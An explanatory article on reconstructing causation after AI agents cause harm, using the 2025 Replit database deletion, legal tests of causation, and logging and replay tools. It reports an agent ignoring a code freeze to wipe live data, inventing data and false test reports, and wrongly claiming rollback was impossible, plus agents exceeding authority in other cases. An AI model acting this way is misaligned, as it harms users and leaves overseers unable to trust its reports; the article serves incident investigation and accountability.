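# Reconstructing counterfactual causation after an AI agent's harmful action

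## What has to be decided after an AI agent causes harm?

In the simplest form of counterfactual causation, one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. To reconstruct causation after an AI agent's harmful action, investigators establish what the agent did, work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, and ask whether a competent actor in the same position would have avoided the harm.

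An *agent* here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reacts to the results. A *tool* is anything the program lets the model operate, such as a web browser, a command line, a mailbox or a bank account. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that an agent also contains ordinary code, called scaffolding, which assembles the text the model receives and passes the model's output to the tools. The model only produces text, so a file is deleted, for example, when the scaffolding executes a line of that text as a command. A *step* is one action and its result, and a *run* is the complete sequence of steps from the task to the end. Each result feeds into the next choice, so a misreading early in a run can affect an action much later.

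Incidents of this kind are becoming more common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose led to harm or served an attacker, 63 of them from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Seventy-two of the 199 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and in 62 of those the agent was doing its job and no attacker was involved.

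### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent about 100 hours building an application on Replit, a platform where people describe software in ordinary language and a coding agent builds it. The application was a demo but held real data, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. On 17 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports. The next day he announced that it had deleted his production database, which held the live records.

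The agent had instructions against this. Those in a project file named replit.md were to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing was to change. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) also includes Lemkin's "eleven times", but there it follows his complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear which instruction he was counting. All of these instructions were only text in a conversation or a file. SaaStr says that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent was able to act throughout.

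The agent also had direct access to the production database while doing development work. Replit at that time used a single database for preview, testing and production. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue and partly admits some responsibility for it: "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database."

The main evidence of what the agent did with that access is its own messages, which Lemkin posted as screenshots. In one, quoted by heise, the agent named the command `npm run db:push` and explained that it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". "Push" commands change a database to match the schema, the plan of tables and columns in the project's code. Prisma, a database software maker, says they are intended for development and warns that they delete any data that no longer fits the schema.

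The agent reported the loss of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. It later wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025), and rated the severity of its own conduct at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, but Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start documentation described the rollback feature as covering database changes.

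Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded in a post on 20 July, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces. He confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He also announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, and said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation.

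### What happened, what caused it, who is answerable

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, separates three questions that most accounts of an incident combine: reconstruction (what happened), causal attribution (what caused it) and accountability (who is answerable). It argues that each needs its own standard of evidence.

Reconstruction comes first because the other two depend on it, and here it is less complete than the headlines suggest. According to the agent's message, the database was already empty before it ran `db:push`. SaaStr's reading is that the agent reacted to empty query results by running destructive commands against live data, which would mean the rows were still there and the query results were misleading. But an earlier command, perhaps one of the agent's own, could already have emptied the tables, leaving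 `db:push` nothing to delete. A push also deletes only rows that no longer match the schema in the code, and SaaStr's article does not describe the schema. Masad's confirmation establishes that the agent deleted production data, but not which command it used. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it reported deleting the database, because "it was wrong", though he may have meant only that the data could be recovered. NDTV quotes Masad promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", which had still not been established.

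A mistake about what happened can invalidate the rest of the analysis. Wang and colleagues mention a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the incident to human error. Analyzing why the agent chose to delete the episodes would have meant explaining something that did not happen.

Even if the order of events were settled and `db:push` did wipe the rows, the question of what caused the loss would still have several true answers. Lemkin's first posts blamed an agent that "ignores all orders", while SaaStr's later article put the shared database at the top of its list. Both can be right, since the loss may have needed both. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to a chain of factors in the system's design, factors in the context of use, and "cognitive errors", their term for failures in how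 the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. In the Replit case, the unenforced freeze was a design factor, the live credentials in a development session were part of the context, and the agent's reaction to an empty query result was a cognitive error. An investigator who stops at the agent's error may miss the cause most worth fixing.

A list of causes is also not enough to decide who must answer for the loss. Replit chose to run everything on one database. Lemkin put real records into a demo application and carried on after a day of fabricated test reports. A third company had supplied the language model (apparently Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, according to heise). Deciding who among them is accountable requires rules about duties, contracts and proof, and courts apply their own tests of causation. Someone can even accept accountability before the facts are established, as Masad did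 when he promised Lemkin a refund in the same post that announced the postmortem.

### A model with three variables

"If the agent had not run the command, the rows would have survived" is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Nobody can observe whether it is true, because the command did run. Judging it requires an account of how the parts of the situation depend on one another. A *structural causal model* is a precise form of such an account. It consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that determines its value from the values of others.

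Three variables are enough for a first sketch of the Replit case:

- *A* is 1 if the agent's session has access to the live database, and 0 if it does not.
- *C* is 1 if the agent runs the destructive command, and 0 if it does not.
- *L* is 1 if live rows are lost, and 0 if they survive.

The model's diagram has one arrow from *A* to *L* and another from *C* to *L*. The equation for the loss is *L* = *A* × *C*, so rows disappear only if the agent has access and runs the command. The equation for the command is *C* = *f*(*U*), where *U* is everything that went into the agent's choice, including the freeze, the earlier conversation, the empty query result and the randomness in how a language model picks its words. In July 2025, *A*, *C* and *L* were all 1.

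An *intervention* sets one variable by hand and lets the rest follow from their rules. The notation *do*(*C* = 0) means that the command does not run, whatever the agent would have chosen. The model then gives *L* = 1 × 0 = 0, and the rows survive. The intervention *do*(*A* = 0) also gives 0. Each factor is therefore a *but-for cause*, something without which the harm would not have happened, and the arithmetic alone does not single out either as *the* cause. The two factors do suggest different remedies. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction meant to secure *C* = 0, while Masad's separation of databases builds *A* = 0 into the system. Replit's current documentation describes that separation, with the agent's sessions connecting to a development database and the published application to another.

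Setting a variable differs from observing it. If data survived more often in past runs where the agent did not use a push command, those runs may have had easier tasks, with no database trouble to react to. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the command with the effect of whatever prompted it. An intervention separates the two by cutting the link between *U* and *C*. A counterfactual about one particular event also holds *U* as it actually was, with the same conversation, project and data, and changes only the command.

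The sketch omits an arrow from *A* to *C*, though access probably influenced the choice, since the agent was reacting to a query on the database it could reach. More seriously, the rule *L* = *A* × *C* assumes that the rows existed when the command ran. Let *E* be 1 if something had already emptied the tables. Then *L* is 1 if *E* is 1, or if *A* and *C* are both 1. If *E* = 1, the intervention *do*(*C* = 0) does not change *L*, so `db:push` is not a cause of the loss. The value of *E* cannot be determined from the model. Sardianos and colleagues count this among the main limits of formal theories of causation, which start from a causal model and do not recover one from doubtful evidence.

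### Removing the choice and replacing the chooser

The question of whether the agent was to blame combines two counterfactual questions. The first is whether the harm would still have occurred if the agent's choice had been removed or changed. The second is whether it would still have occurred if a competent actor had faced the same task and circumstances in the agent's place. In the model, answering the first means setting *C* to 0. Answering the second means replacing the agent's decision rule *f* with another rule *g* and letting *C* take whatever value *g* produces, which may well be 1.

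If the agent's account of events is accurate, the rows would have survived both without the command and with a competent developer in the agent's place. A developer who had been told to change nothing, and who then found a table unexpectedly empty, would presumably have stopped and asked.

Suppose instead that the step that wiped the rows was a routine run of the project's tests, which happened to use the live database. This is plausible, since The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. Wang and colleagues built their controlled reconstruction of the incident around this step, and current models wiped the rows in about half of the sessions, but in none of 15 where the tests had a temporary database. Removing the agent's choice would still save the data, because without the test run there would be no deletion, but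 replacing the agent with a competent developer might not. Developers run tests to check their work, a test run does not look like a change that a freeze forbids, and SaaStr's own team did not know that the databases were the same. A competent developer with the same beliefs would have run the tests and lost the same rows. The agent's choice would then be a but-for cause of the harm, even though competence would not have prevented it.

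The answer depends heavily on what this developer knows. One who reads the project's configuration before running anything might notice where the tests point, and then the answer changes back. How careful and well informed the *comparator* (the competent actor used as the yardstick) should be is a choice that needs its own justification.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. Nothing enforced the freeze, and The Register reports that on 20 July the agent broke another one seconds after Lemkin had complained that freezes could not be enforced. If only the `db:push` command were removed, the same agent might well have issued a similar command a few steps later. Removing the command would then not have saved the rows, whereas a competent actor who took over for the rest of the run would have left the database alone. An investigator therefore has to state whether the counterfactual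 changes one action or every choice from that point on.

The harm must be defined just as precisely. If the harm is the loss of rows from the live database, the candidate causes are the command and the access. If it is the time Lemkin spent believing his data was gone for good, the causes include the false statement about rollback, which SaaStr writes nearly prevented the recovery. Without that statement, Lemkin would have had less reason to doubt that a rollback would work. A competent support engineer with Replit's documentation would have told him to try one. By Masad's account, the agent did not have the proper documents, but a competent actor without them could still have said that it did not know.

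## Which tests of causation do courts use?

Courts divide causation into two parts. Factual causation concerns whether the harm would have happened anyway. Legal causation, which American courts call proximate cause, concerns whether someone whose fault made a difference should have to pay for the result. To decide factual causation, English and American courts usually start with the but-for test.

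### The but-for test

A defendant's fault passes the but-for test if the claimant would have avoided the loss had the defendant acted properly. The standard English illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969). Three night watchmen came to a London casualty department, vomiting after drinking tea. A nurse telephoned the doctor on duty, who told them, without seeing them, to go home and call their own doctors. One of the men, William Barnett, died a few hours later from arsenic in the tea.

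The judge held that the doctor had been negligent, and then considered what a competent doctor would have done, which was to examine Barnett and admit him. But arsenic poisoning is rare, and on the medical evidence nobody would have identified it and given the antidote in time. Barnett would have died anyway, so his widow lost the case.

The judge compared what happened with what would have happened under a careful doctor, rather than an absent one. In the Replit model, this is closer to replacing the agent's decision rule than to deleting its command. The judge also had to trace the careful doctor's steps (examination, admission, tests and antidote), and the claim failed because the antidote would have come too late.

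A claimant has to show that proper conduct would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that some legal systems instead require a probability close to 90 percent. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, a claimant who shows a 51 percent probability recovers the whole loss, while one who shows 49 percent recovers nothing. Some courts compensate claimants for a lost chance of a better outcome, but mainly in medical malpractice cases.

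The but-for test fails when two faults would each have been enough to cause the harm, so courts then use alternatives such as the "substantial factor" and NESS tests. Otherwise, lawyers expect it to work for AI much as it does elsewhere. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. According to a law firm's summary, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers the test flexible enough for AI, but expects problems with evidence when a system is too opaque for anyone to establish what would have happened without the fault. The statement does not bind courts, but another firm's commentary, Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

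### Limits on responsibility

Every harm has many but-for causes, so courts need a way to narrow them down. Barnett, for example, would have lived if his employer had never hired him, but nobody would sue the employer for hiring him.

Courts rely heavily on foreseeability to limit liability. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. The majority of New York's highest court held that the railroad owed Palsgraf no duty of care, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she was. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty of care to people in general, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, as part of proximate cause. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) shows that American courts still disagree about where foreseeability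 belongs. Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped it from the question of duty, while most states consider it there and again at breach and proximate cause. For proximate cause, courts usually ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that the defendant should have foreseen.

A loss can be foreseeable and still fall outside the scope of liability. In a 1996 House of Lords judgment, Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have skipped and suffers an injury unrelated to the knee. The bad advice is a but-for cause of the injury, but the doctor is not liable, because the risk of such an injury is not what made the advice careless. Something similar could arise in the Replit case. If honest test reports would have led Lemkin to abandon the application before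 18 July, the agent's false reports were a but-for cause of the lost rows. The loss might still fall outside the scope of liability, because the danger in a false test report is faulty software rather than an emptied database.

An intervening act occurs between the fault and the harm and is independent enough to "break the chain" of causation. In the taskforce's example, as Freshfields relates it, a knife manufacturer presumably knows that some buyers will misuse knives but is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. Less deliberate acts tend not to break the chain. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), a man threw a lighted firework into a covered market, two bystanders in turn threw it onward to protect themselves and the goods on sale, and it put out another person's eye. The court held the original thrower liable.

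### From breach to choice to harm

In *Barnett*, a doctor made the bad choice, and the hospital was responsible for his conduct. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Nor can anyone be vicariously liable for it in English law, as an employer is for an employee. Mishcon de Reya explains that, in the taskforce's view, vicarious liability requires another person who is liable in the first place. A claimant in negligence therefore has to find a *breach*, a failure to take the care that the law requires, by the developer, the company that deployed the agent or the person using it.

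There are ways around this. Someone with a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, is likely to be liable for harm done by an AI even if they were not careless in using it. Parties to a contract can also agree on who bears which losses, and Freshfields reports that the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within an AI supply chain. Lemkin was Replit's customer, so a claim over the deleted records would probably have started with Replit's terms of service.

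Where the claim does depend on a breach, the but-for question usually has two links. Would better conduct by the defendant have changed the agent's choice? And would the changed choice have prevented the harm? Let *p* be the probability that the agent would have chosen differently, and *q* the probability that the rows would then have survived. Some precautions work even if the agent does exactly what it did before, so let *r* be the probability that the rows survive although the choice stays the same. All three are judgments about the actual incident, made in the light of everything known about it. The probability that better conduct would have saved the rows is

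P(saved) = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Suppose a court treated the agent's lack of proper documentation, which Masad admitted, as a breach by Replit. Suppose also that with that documentation, the agent would have had a 65 percent chance of not running the destructive command, so *p* = 0.65. (All figures here are invented.) The rows would then have survived only if they were still in the database when the command ran, say with probability 0.8, and the agent did not issue a similar command later, say with probability 0.9, so *q* = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Documentation does nothing if the agent runs the command anyway, so *r* = 0. The result is 0.65 × 0.72, or about 0.47. Lemkin would lose because this is below 0.5, even though each separate probability is above it.

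A judge might reach a different result from the same evidence. English courts treat a past event as certain once they find it more likely than not, a rule that Lord Diplock stated in *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970). Whether the rows were still there is a question about the past, so a judge who found that they probably were would count this as certain. The probability would then be 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59, and Lemkin would win.

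A claim based on the shared database is much easier to prove. Separate databases might not have changed the agent's choice, so *p* could be 0. But the command would have run on a development copy, and so would any earlier destructive command from the same agent. With *r* at 0.95, the probability that separation would have saved the rows is 0.95, and the court does not need to know why the agent acted. Lemkin would still have to show that running everything on one database was careless by the standards of July 2025.

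A claim against the company that supplied the language model would be the hardest, because it rests entirely on the first link. Herbosch notes that even a well-designed and properly trained agent sometimes makes harmful errors, so it is hard for a victim to prove that better training would have prevented a particular one. A similar problem arises when the alleged fault is relying on an agent at all, since a human doing the same work might also have made a mistake.

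The same test can apply to the user's own conduct. If Lemkin had filled his demo with invented records, there would have been no real records to lose. In English law, a claimant's carelessness normally reduces the damages rather than defeating the claim. Mishcon de Reya notes that the taskforce applies this rule to AI, giving the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

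### Does the agent's choice break the chain?

Even if both links hold, the defendant can argue that the agent's choice was an intervening act. Neither the defendant nor any other person made that choice.

Several scholars think this argument is strong under existing law. Abungu discusses Mark Chinen, who argues that a system that develops on its own breaks the link between human decisions and the harm. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland hold that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the causal connection even when a human error can be proved. These scholars are criticizing the law more than defending developers, and Chinen concludes that liability for autonomous systems needs a fundamental rethink.

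According to Freshfields, the taskforce instead concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It accepts that an autonomous act is closer in substance to a human decision than to a natural event, which might suggest that the act breaks the chain of causation as a criminal's decision does. But if it did, there might be nobody to hold responsible. The taskforce also thinks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the more an agent can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

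Victims' lawyers wanted more certainty. Replying to the draft statement, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) agreed that an AI's decisions are neither natural events nor the acts of other people, the two familiar categories of intervening act. It warned that if courts treated behavior an AI had "learned" as a new act that broke the chain of causation, injured people would have no one to claim against. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had raised the possibility of such "liability gaps" in 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin.

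Herbosch also doubts that intervening acts will matter much in AI cases, but for a different reason. American law recognizes "enabling torts", in which one party's negligence makes another's possible, so a deployer's carelessness does not necessarily relieve a careless developer of liability. That argument concerns human intervention, but it would be odd if a program's mistake protected the developer better than a person's would. When a criminal's choice breaks the chain of causation, the victim can at least sue the criminal, whereas an agent has no assets and no legal existence. An agent's reaction to an unexpected query result also looks more like a bystander throwing a firework onward than like a stabbing.

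California has settled part of the causation question by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, so it was not in effect at the time of the Replit incident.

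The bill was a precaution, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant using the defense successfully. It gives the example of Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI behaved. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), records September amendments that clarified the bill's effect on defenses and evidence. The final text expressly allows "any other affirmative defense", including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

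So the statute still requires the plaintiff to prove both causal links. In a case like Lemkin's, Replit could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense. It could still argue that documentation would have made no difference, that the rows were already gone, or that nobody could have foreseen such an act. The last argument is very close to the forbidden defense, since an agent's autonomy is usually what makes its acts hard to foresee. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

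### Is an agent's conduct foreseeable?

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how the court describes what happened. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a coding agent would see an apparently empty database during a freeze and respond by pushing a schema to the live system. It is much easier to predict that an agent with access to live data might destroy some of it against instructions. Herbosch argues that courts should use the broader description, because tort law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and with current AI systems it generally is. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a similar proposal for proximate cause.

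Abungu also argues that it would be unfair for an agent's unpredictability to protect developers in court, because they created it. They choose model designs that they cannot fully interpret, because those designs perform better, and they deliberately leave decisions to the agent instead of programming each one. Abungu proposes that judges accept from the start that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and leave the details of each case to the jury when it decides breach and proximate cause. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not have helped Lemkin.

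One weakness of the argument is that nobody could build a comparable coding agent from some of the more transparent designs Abungu mentions, such as decision trees and rule-based systems. A developer's realistic choices are whether to release an agent, what to let it access and when to require human approval. But these choices are enough to support the argument, because each affects how much damage an unpredictable agent can do.

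Against this view, Yavar Bathaee, whom Abungu also discusses, asks how a "reasonable person" could foresee a system's behavior if the people who built it cannot. Foreseeability would also no longer limit liability if harm were described too broadly, since any accident is foreseeable under the description "software sometimes goes wrong". *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) adds that general foreseeability can help to show that a developer owed some duty of care, but does not show how to divide the fault when developer, deployer and user could all have foreseen the same danger.

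In the Replit case, there is a strong argument that the harm was foreseeable, even if it is described fairly narrowly, because Prisma had warned about push commands and Lemkin had complained the day before. Courts look at what a defendant knew or should have known when it acted, so the argument that nobody could have known gets weaker with time. Given the incidents that Wang and colleagues have collected, a company that gives an agent unrestricted access to live data today has far more warning than Replit had.

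### Tools, collaborators and drift

Yao tries to get past the argument over foreseeability by asking where a run departed from what the user had authorized. The answer depends on the relationship between the person's plan and the agent's actions, which can take three forms:

- In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step, as with a search engine. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
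- In *collaborative planning*, the person and the agent divide the work. Either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it.
- In *autonomous drift*, the agent pursues an aim that the person never set or approved.

In one example of collaborative planning, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The user hadn't authorized the sponsorship, but it served the user's goal. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility should fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment without asking. When a person acts on an agent's advice, Yao instead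 applies the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, and much depends on whether the system disclosed its sources and its uncertainty.

Yao compares drift to an employee's "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for purposes of their own and the employer is not liable. A human employee would be liable instead, but an AI agent cannot be, so Yao assigns the loss to the developer under strict product liability for a defective design. This may help victims less than it seems to, because Herbosch observes that American law on design defects is mostly not strict. The claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

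The classification applies to individual steps, and Yao gives four questions for sorting them from the log. The first is whether a person had set an overall objective. In the Replit case, the objective was to build an application. The second is whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connected that objective to the harmful step. By the agent's own account it did, since the agent was reacting to a database that appeared empty. The third is whether the step was within the permissions the user had granted. The agent had the access it needed, but the freeze forbade the step. The fourth is whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible change, without asking for confirmation, and it did. The deletion therefore counts as collaborative planning with an unauthorized means rather than drift, which points toward Replit being responsible. The false statement about rollback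 falls under advice. A misrepresentation claim would require justifiable reliance and a resulting loss, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway.

Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions. The framework also cannot replace the but-for test, because a step can be unauthorized without making any difference. For example, `db:push` would still have been unauthorized if the tables had already been empty, but it would have changed nothing.

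## What must be recorded so that a run can be replayed?

A proper log would show whether the tables were already empty. An investigator could look up the query that seemed to return nothing, the exact response, and which database sent it. With a fuller record, the investigator could also restore the project as it stood just before `db:push` and let the agent choose again. That record would have to include everything the agent's next choice depended on, such as text that the scaffolding added without the user seeing it.

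### The contents of the log

Ezell and colleagues divide the information investigators need into three categories: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. An activity log contains inputs and outputs, and they recommend keeping one for every component of the agent. For example, if the scaffolding cut an error message out of a tool's response, the error would not appear in a log of the model alone.

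Most of the following items come from their list:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Separates what the developer told the agent from what the user told it |
| All other model inputs, such as messages, files and web pages | Shows whether an instruction like Lemkin's freeze was still in the text the model received at the harmful step |
| Model outputs, including any written reasoning | Shows which action the model chose and what plan it wrote down first |
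| Model version | Lets investigators test the same model rather than its successor |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | Shows how much chance entered the choice, and sometimes allows an exact repeat |
| Tool calls, responses and errors | Shows what the agent attempted and what came back |
| State of each tool before, during and after use | Shows, for example, whether the rows existed when the command ran |
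| Memory carried over from earlier sessions | May contain a mistaken belief that the agent acted on |
| Permissions and credentials | Shows what the agent could reach and who gave it access |
| Timestamps and session identifiers | Puts the logs of different components in a single order |

*Temperature* controls how random the choice of each word is. At 0, the model should always pick the most probable word. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator.

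Often no single party has all the information needed to replay a run. The developer has the system prompt and the scaffolding code, but the user may be the only one who knows which software libraries were on the machine or which account settings were active. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

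Inputs are easy to leave out because outputs look more interesting. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They first reviewed 184 failures from an older collection whose logs contain only what the agents wrote, and judged that in at least 21 percent of them a developer could not reliably say what went wrong. They then collected 220 failed runs with complete records, had experts mark the decisive step in each, and asked language models to find it. The best method that worked from the log alone found the right step in 30 percent of cases with the full record, 19 percent without the inputs, and 17 percent when details of the task and the agents' configuration were also missing. These were failed tasks rather than harmful incidents, and newer models would probably score higher, but even a better model cannot recover an instruction that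 was never saved.

### Two histories with the same log

A log can contain every action and still omit the fact needed to decide the case. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the example of a company that wants to know how much harm a new safety gate would prevent. A second model, the monitor, gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the gate stops the run when a score is too high. The company has logs from a period without a gate. Its question is counterfactual, much like an investigator's question about whether a missing precaution would have prevented a loss.

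In one example, a run has four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a limit of 0.94 would have ended the run before the third action took effect. The log records that the run caused harm, but not when. If the second action did the harm, the gate would have come too late, but if the fourth did, the gate would have prevented it. The log would be the same in both cases. Collecting thousands more logs of this kind would not help, because they would also omit when the harm occurred.

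Zhao and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let *g*(*τ*) be what the log keeps of a run *τ*, and let *c*(*τ*) be the harm that would remain under the new gate. For runs that the gate would either stop or leave alone, the log is sufficient exactly when

*g*(*τ*₁) = *g*(*τ*₂) implies *c*(*τ*₁) = *c*(*τ*₂)

Two runs with different answers must have different logs. In the example, *c* is 1 for the first history and 0 for the second, but both have the same log, so the log doesn't record enough.

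Recording harm at each step made a large difference in a test on 300 runs of an agent working at a command line. With those records, the upper bound on the share of runs in which the gate would leave harm was 6.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Without them, the bound was 15.9 percent, because any harmful run that the gate would have stopped might have done its damage before the gate stopped it. On a second set of logs, the bounds were 5.1 and 11.1 percent.

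The Replit case has the same gap. A log showing that the agent ran `db:push` and that the rows were gone by evening is consistent with both *E* = 0, where the command destroyed them, and *E* = 1, where something else had already destroyed them. Recording a row count after each step would distinguish these cases with almost no overhead.

### Replaying the run

Long before AI agents existed, programmers had to debug failures that appeared once in a thousand runs and disappeared when anyone looked for them. A record-and-replay debugger saves everything that enters a program from outside, such as the data it reads and the time on the clock, then reruns the program with those inputs. This reproduces the original run because ordinary code gives the same output for the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this method to agents by treating the result of each language model call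 as another outside input, so the replay uses the recorded output instead of calling the model again.

A replay of an agent's run then goes roughly as follows:

1. Restore the starting state, including the files, databases, memory and conversation.
2. Run the scaffolding. When it calls the model, return the output that the model gave originally.
3. When that output calls a tool, check the call against the log and return the recorded response without operating the tool.
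4. Compare the next input that the scaffolding assembles for the model with the recorded one. If they differ, something that affected the run is missing from the record.
5. Repeat until the step under investigation. From there, change one thing and let the agent continue live, which makes it a rerun.

Chawla and Koul (2026) built Chronicle, a tool that records much of what a replay needs. Developers mark each point where the agent calls the model, uses a tool or decides which component acts next, and Chronicle saves the input and output. It numbers the calls, so that in a replay the third call to the model gets the third recorded answer. If the new run makes more or fewer calls of some kind than the original, the replay stops with an error. This check does not detect calls that switch order, and it does not cover anything the developers forgot to mark. A marked call can also depend on something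 outside its recorded input, such as a clock or a database that has since changed.

In tests on six small incidents, including the deletion of a production file, Chronicle reproduced each run identically 20 times. The agents used a simulated model, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with a real provider. Recording took 23 microseconds per call, compared with about three seconds for a call to a small real model on a laptop. Each saved call took up at most 1.44 kilobytes, though a working coding agent's inputs would take up far more.

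Replay can answer some causal questions without rerunning the model. In one of the six incidents, a customer asked for a trade worth about $1,000, and the agent read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul ran the model's recorded order through a new version of the trading tool that limited the value of a sale, and the tool blocked it. Investigators could test the effect of Replit's shared database in the same way, by running the recorded command in a copy of the project with separate databases and checking whether the live rows survive. The result would be evidence about *r*, the probability that a precaution saves the data even if the agent's choice stays the same.

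The first step, restoring the state, is easy to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues had one agent work in a set of files for up to seven steps before a second agent took over. The second agent caused harm in 11.5 percent of these runs. It caused harm in 17.8 percent of runs when it started from a clean set of files, but in just under 12 percent when it started from a copy of the files saved at the handover. An investigator who restarted the agent with clean files would have overestimated how often it caused harm by about half. Zhao and colleagues compared only files when they checked the restored states, but a real incident may also depend on running programs, open connections and other companies' servers.

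### Why the same model gives different answers

Replaying recorded outputs works whether or not the model would produce them again, but a rerun lets the model choose afresh, so its output may differ even when the input is the same. At temperature 0 the same input should always produce the same text, but models that a company runs for many customers at once often vary even then. Shah notes that some frontier models do not accept a temperature setting.

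The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A common theory was that the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, so the sums differ slightly each time.

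*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found this explanation incomplete, because multiplying the same two large matrices on a graphics chip 1,000 times gives results that are identical to the last bit. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), it gives the main cause as varying load on the server. A provider processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. A different batch size can change how the chip groups its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. If two possible next words are almost tied, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward can differ, including the commands an agent issues.

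In the company's experiment, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten calculations are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the output, and that in models that reason at length, small early differences can grow into different chains of thought.

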